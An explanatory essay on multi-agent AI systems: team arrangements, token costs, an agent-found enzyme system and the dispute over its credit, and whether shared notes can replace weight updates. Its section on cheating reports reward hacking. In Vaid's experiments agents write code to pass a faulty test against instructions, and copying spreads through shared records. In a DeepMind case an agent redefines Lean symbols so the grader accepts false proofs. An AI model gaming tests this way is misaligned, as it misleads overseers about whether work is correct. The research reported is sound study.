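GPT-5 improved its protein mixtures by reading files of earlier results, apparently without any change to its weights. Many copies of a language model can work together in the same way. Each copy, or agent, gets a task and tools such as web search, and shares its findings as messages, notes or files. Hinton thought that copies of a model had an advantage over people because they could exchange weights instead of sentences. Agents that share text give up that advantage, but people can check what they tell each other, and a good note can help a thousand agents without retraining.

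### Votes, peers and coordinators

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, distinguish four ways to organise a team:

- Independent agents attempt the same task separately, and software combines their answers, for example by a vote.
- Peers send each other messages while they work.
- A coordinator divides the task among workers and combines their results.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its workers can also message each other.

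A majority vote helps if the agents are usually right and make different mistakes. If five agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. If each agent is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, which is worse than a single agent. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and if all five always agree, the vote adds nothing.

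Peer agents can use each other's discoveries before any of them has finished, but mistakes can spread just as quickly. A coordinator divides the work among agents that each have their own context, so ten workers can together read ten times as much text as one model can hold at once. The coordinator can also check each result before using it. In Kim and colleagues' tests, independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a coordinator.

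### Four times the tokens, or the same number

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built its research tool around a coordinator. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes the process:

1. A lead agent plans the research and saves the plan in case its context fills up.
2. It creates several subagents, typically three to five, and gives each a separate question.
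3. The subagents search at the same time and return condensed findings.
4. The lead agent combines these and creates more subagents if something is missing.
5. Another agent matches the claims in the final report to their sources.

On the company's own test, a team led by Claude Opus 4 beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The team split up the work and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

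The team also used far more computing. By Anthropic's figures, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat and a team about 15 times as many, so the team used nearly four times as many as the single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic says teams work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". So the 90.2% is a fair measure of what customers gain, but it doesn't show that a team is better than one agent using the same number of tokens.

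Kim and colleagues made that comparison in 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, giving teams and single agents the same tools, instructions and computing budgets. The changes below are relative to a single agent's score.

| Task | Arrangement | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | Coordinator | +80.8% |
| Web navigation | Peers | +9.2% |
| Planning in a game | All four kinds of team | −39% to −70% |

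If a single agent scored 30%, a gain of 80.8% would bring the score to 54%, and a loss of 70% would reduce it to 9%.

Financial analysis probably benefits from a team because the work splits into mostly separate parts. One agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its debts, and neither needs to know much about the other's work. In the planning game, each step depends on the ones before it, so an agent that takes over partway through first has to find out what has already happened.

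A team of agents uses tokens on messages and on repeated background reading. Suppose the total budget is 100,000 tokens, and each agent has to read 10,000 tokens of background. A single agent has 90,000 left for the task, while four agents have 60,000 between them, minus whatever they use on messages. Tasks with many tools have the same problem, because each agent has to learn to use the tools with a smaller budget.

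Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. This suggests that better models will need teams for fewer tasks, though the 45% is only a rough guide because the formula behind it explained just 37% of the variation in performance. The formula was better at predicting which arrangement would perform best, and did so correctly in 87% of the cases that Kim and colleagues had held back to test it.

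The losses fit Tran and Kiela's finding that a single agent usually matched or beat a team with the same allowance of thinking tokens. Their questions required several facts in sequence, so they were more like the planning game than the list of board members.

Adding more agents to a team eventually makes coordination harder, even on work that divides fairly well. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested teams of agents that build web applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams as coordination took up more of the work. But token use doesn't measure the quality of the software, so eight isn't necessarily the best team size.

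A wasteful team may still be worth using if it finishes sooner. Anthropic reports that running subagents and their tools in parallel cut the time needed to answer complex research questions by up to 90%.

### The search for a new enzyme

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that a much larger team of agents had made a discovery in biology. The agents, which ran the model Claude Mythos 5, looked for unfamiliar systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Bacteria often use these enzymes against viruses, and biologists use them as laboratory tools.

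*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search in which scientists gave the agents one research brief and a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. For each task, one agent planned and did the work while another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. After 21.5 hours, 949 agent sessions and 215.6 million tokens, they had collected about 200,000 groups of enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and written 19 reports for people to review.

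The discovery came from a side investigation, in which one agent examined the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme and noted that a repeating pattern was visible "by eye". Before reporting the pattern, the agent counted the repeats and checked whether any known system had a similar layout and whether anyone had already published the finding.

Ordinary software would probably have missed the pattern. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that such software sorts sequences by features researchers specify in advance. A person can notice something nobody specified, but can't inspect a database of that size. The agents could read unfamiliar DNA with some judgement, and enough sessions ran to cover a lot of it.

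Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene, and a row of 3 to 21 repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. The row resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, that part stores the guides that direct an enzyme to its target. Anthropic's scientists found that the ART repeats produce separate short RNAs, which made up as much as 8% of one virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. The repeats therefore probably have a function, but nobody knows what it is, and nobody has shown that ART can edit genes.

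### Who found it, and with how much help

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that the company's scientists gave "only high-level direction". In *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Hunt (2026) reported for CNN that this claim soon became controversial.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre had used Claude extensively during his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen and kept drafts and analyses in a private Claude account. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that he told CNN his unpublished work described "essentially the same finding". Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that researchers say they had studied these structures since 2022.

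Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more human direction and earlier knowledge than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. Recul reports that Anthropic did not respond to CNN's request for comment. Outsiders can't yet compare Mestre's unpublished research with Anthropic's, so his claim to have been first is unproven.

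Evidence beyond Mestre's account also supports the case for human guidance. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told CNN that such systems are good at grunt work when experts direct them, and noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. People chose the enzyme family, which was already a promising place to look, reviewed the 19 reports, and did the laboratory work. The agents seem to have noticed the repeats without being pointed to them, but within a search that experts had designed.

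### Would one agent have found the same thing?

A single agent could probably have noticed the repeats too, if it had enough time. The database was complete before the search began, so every agent could look up the same data. Suppose an agent had a 0.3% chance of noticing the repeats in each session. The chance of noticing them in at least one of 949 sessions is 94%, whether the sessions run at the same time or one after another. A single agent processing 100 tokens a second would get through 215.6 million tokens in 25 days.

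A single agent couldn't keep all that text in its context, though. The average session used about 227,000 tokens, so the agent would have to stop regularly, write notes and start again with an almost empty context. It would then differ from the team mainly in having to run its sessions one at a time.

One good argument that the team would still do better is that an agent that reads its own earlier notes may keep following the same theory, while a fresh agent may look somewhere else. Anthropic gives this as a reason for using subagents with separate contexts. ART turned up on a side path that a focused agent might have skipped. But the lone agent could get much of the same variety by not reading its notes in some sessions.

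Anthropic could settle the question by repeating the search several times with a team and several times with one agent working in sequence, using the same brief and the same number of tokens. Counting the runs that found ART would also show whether the original discovery was lucky.

If Mestre is right, a few researchers found the pattern without 949 agent sessions, so the team's advantage would be speed. That advantage is also limited to reading existing data. Another thousand agents could search the same database for similar repeats, but someone has to do experiments to find out what ART does.

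### Cheating in the shared record

Agents that learn from each other's work can also learn to cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test.

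Only 7% of agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, cheated when they worked alone. In teams, every agent could see the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether each submission had been accepted. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and could see the latest code of six neighbours, without any labels. Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The overall share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%.

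The comparison between neighbours could exaggerate the effect, because agents near a cheater may also have other things in common. Vaid's smaller experiments avoided this problem by changing only what an agent saw. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44% to 96% with GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% with the older GPT-4.1. This is strong evidence that seeing an accepted cheat makes these models cheat more.

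Teammates weren't the only cause of the cheating. A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Their instructions said that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone were told the same thing, 30 of 68 cheated too.

Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission and shows other agents how to pass. The second effect helps explain why rejecting a cheat isn't enough to stop others from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who saw the cheats copied them. Since very few agents cheated when the record contained only honest work, deleting a cheat from the record would probably be safer than marking it as rejected.

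Claude Opus 5.5 was not susceptible, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The agents in the networks stopped cheating when they moved on to a second problem, so it didn't become a general habit there.

Google DeepMind had a similar problem with 100 agents that wrote proofs in Lean. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent discovered that it could change the meaning of the symbols in a theorem, which made an unproven conjecture trivially true without changing its text. The grader accepted the proofs, and they were automatically stored in a shared library, where other agents found them while looking for good techniques.

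The technology site tbreak reports that the agents had solved 37 problems honestly before the trick helped them clear the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents objected, for example by auditing proofs or warning the others, but they could not stop it. A shared library is meant to spread whatever gets results, so this one needed a better check on what counted as a result.

### The saxophone and the notebook

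Patel doubts that written notes can replace updating a model's weights. He imagines a student who tries to play the saxophone for the first time, then writes notes for the next student, who has never played either. That student tries, adds to the notes and hands them on. Patel argues that however long this continues, no student will play well at the first attempt, because the experience has to accumulate in someone's brain. He expects the same of many skills that AI agents need at work.

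He is surely right about saxophones. The robots that learned to push a plug into a phone faced a similar task. They improved by changing their weights, and written advice would probably not have helped them much.

But an AI agent is rarely a complete beginner. A language model has already practised writing, programming and searching in training, so a new job often requires only some missing facts and a few changes in method. A better comparison might be a professional clarinettist who is taking up the saxophone and gets notes from another clarinettist, which could save her a lot of time.

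In a small example from Anthropic's research tool, agents kept making mistakes with tools that had poor descriptions. The company had one agent test a faulty tool dozens of times and rewrite its description to help other agents avoid the problems it had found. Anthropic reports that later agents using the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time. The agents shared experience through text, without any weight averaging, but a badly described tool leaves unusually large room for improvement.

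Longer records can help too. In *ESCROW*, a record of past fixes largely stopped new updates from bringing back a business agent's old problems.

Notes between agents can also contain working programs, which Patel's saxophone example leaves out. A saxophone student can't leave her successor anything that plays the instrument, but an agent that spends a day learning to extract figures from a company's badly formatted invoices can write a program that does so and save it with its notes. The next agent can then run the program instead of learning the skill.

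Summaries lose information. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record. When they continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen a cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%, and the difference from 32% could be chance. Losing a bad habit is welcome, but useful habits might be lost in the same way.

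However, this doesn't show that the agents needed new weights, because the weights were frozen in both cases and the full conversation was also text. A longer or better record might have passed on more of the first agent's behaviour.

Longer records give each agent more to reread. An agent that read 50,000 tokens of notes before each of 10,000 tasks would read 500 million tokens, more than twice the total for the DNA search. Knowledge in a model's weights doesn't have to be reread, but updating the weights can erase older knowledge, which is the main difficulty of continual learning.

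A direct test would have 100 agents attempt the same kind of task in sequence, once each. Each agent would read the notes of all the agents before it, while a second model would train on records of the same attempts. If the agents' scores levelled off well below the trained model's, Patel would be right about that kind of task. He would probably be right about tasks that depend on timing and touch, but wrong about tasks that a program can do.

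Patel's biologist, who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, is a harder case. She may recognise the cells without being able to explain how, so written advice might not help the next agent much. But she could add 50 labelled images from her laboratory to the notes, and a frozen model could compare each new slide with them.
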